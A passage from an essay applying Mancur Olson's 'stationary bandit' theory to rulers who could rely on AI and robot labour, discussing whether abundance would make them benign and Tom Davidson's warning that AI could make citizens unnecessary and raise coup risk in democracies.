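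If Sandberg is right, a longer life for the ruler would not help the factory's owner much. Four extra years in power would bring the tax to $80 million, and the ruler would still gain by taking the factory. Rulers must expect both to live long and to keep power long to have the patience Olson describes. Even then, a ruler planning for centuries might hold back education or industry for fear that a richer public would eventually demand democracy.

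Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether such rulers act like profit-seeking owners, and names Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson's argument also depends on rulers needing what their subjects produce. If AI and robots did the work, a ruler could live off their output and would lose little by letting the population become poor.

Past rulers often robbed people to pay for armies, or forced them to work and fight. A ruler with abundant technology would have less practical reason to harm anyone, and could give everyone a comfortable life, including treatment for ageing, with a tiny share of the available resources. Founders who expected their rivals to rule this way would have less reason to seize power themselves. However, the same belief could ease the conscience of someone planning a takeover who wanted to think that nobody would suffer.

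People can also come to harm because the powerful do not need them. Settlers in the United States had little use for Native Americans' labour but wanted their land, and drove them off it. A ruler might similarly want land or energy, or might enjoy dominating others, which abundance would not change.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that democracy spread partly because industrial countries benefited from educated and free citizens, and that AI could reverse this by making a healthy, empowered public unnecessary to a country's success. He also pointed out that people have often seized power when they could get away with it. There were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. He fears that AI will create new weaknesses in the armed forces of those democracies, which would make their good record a poor guide to their future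 risk.
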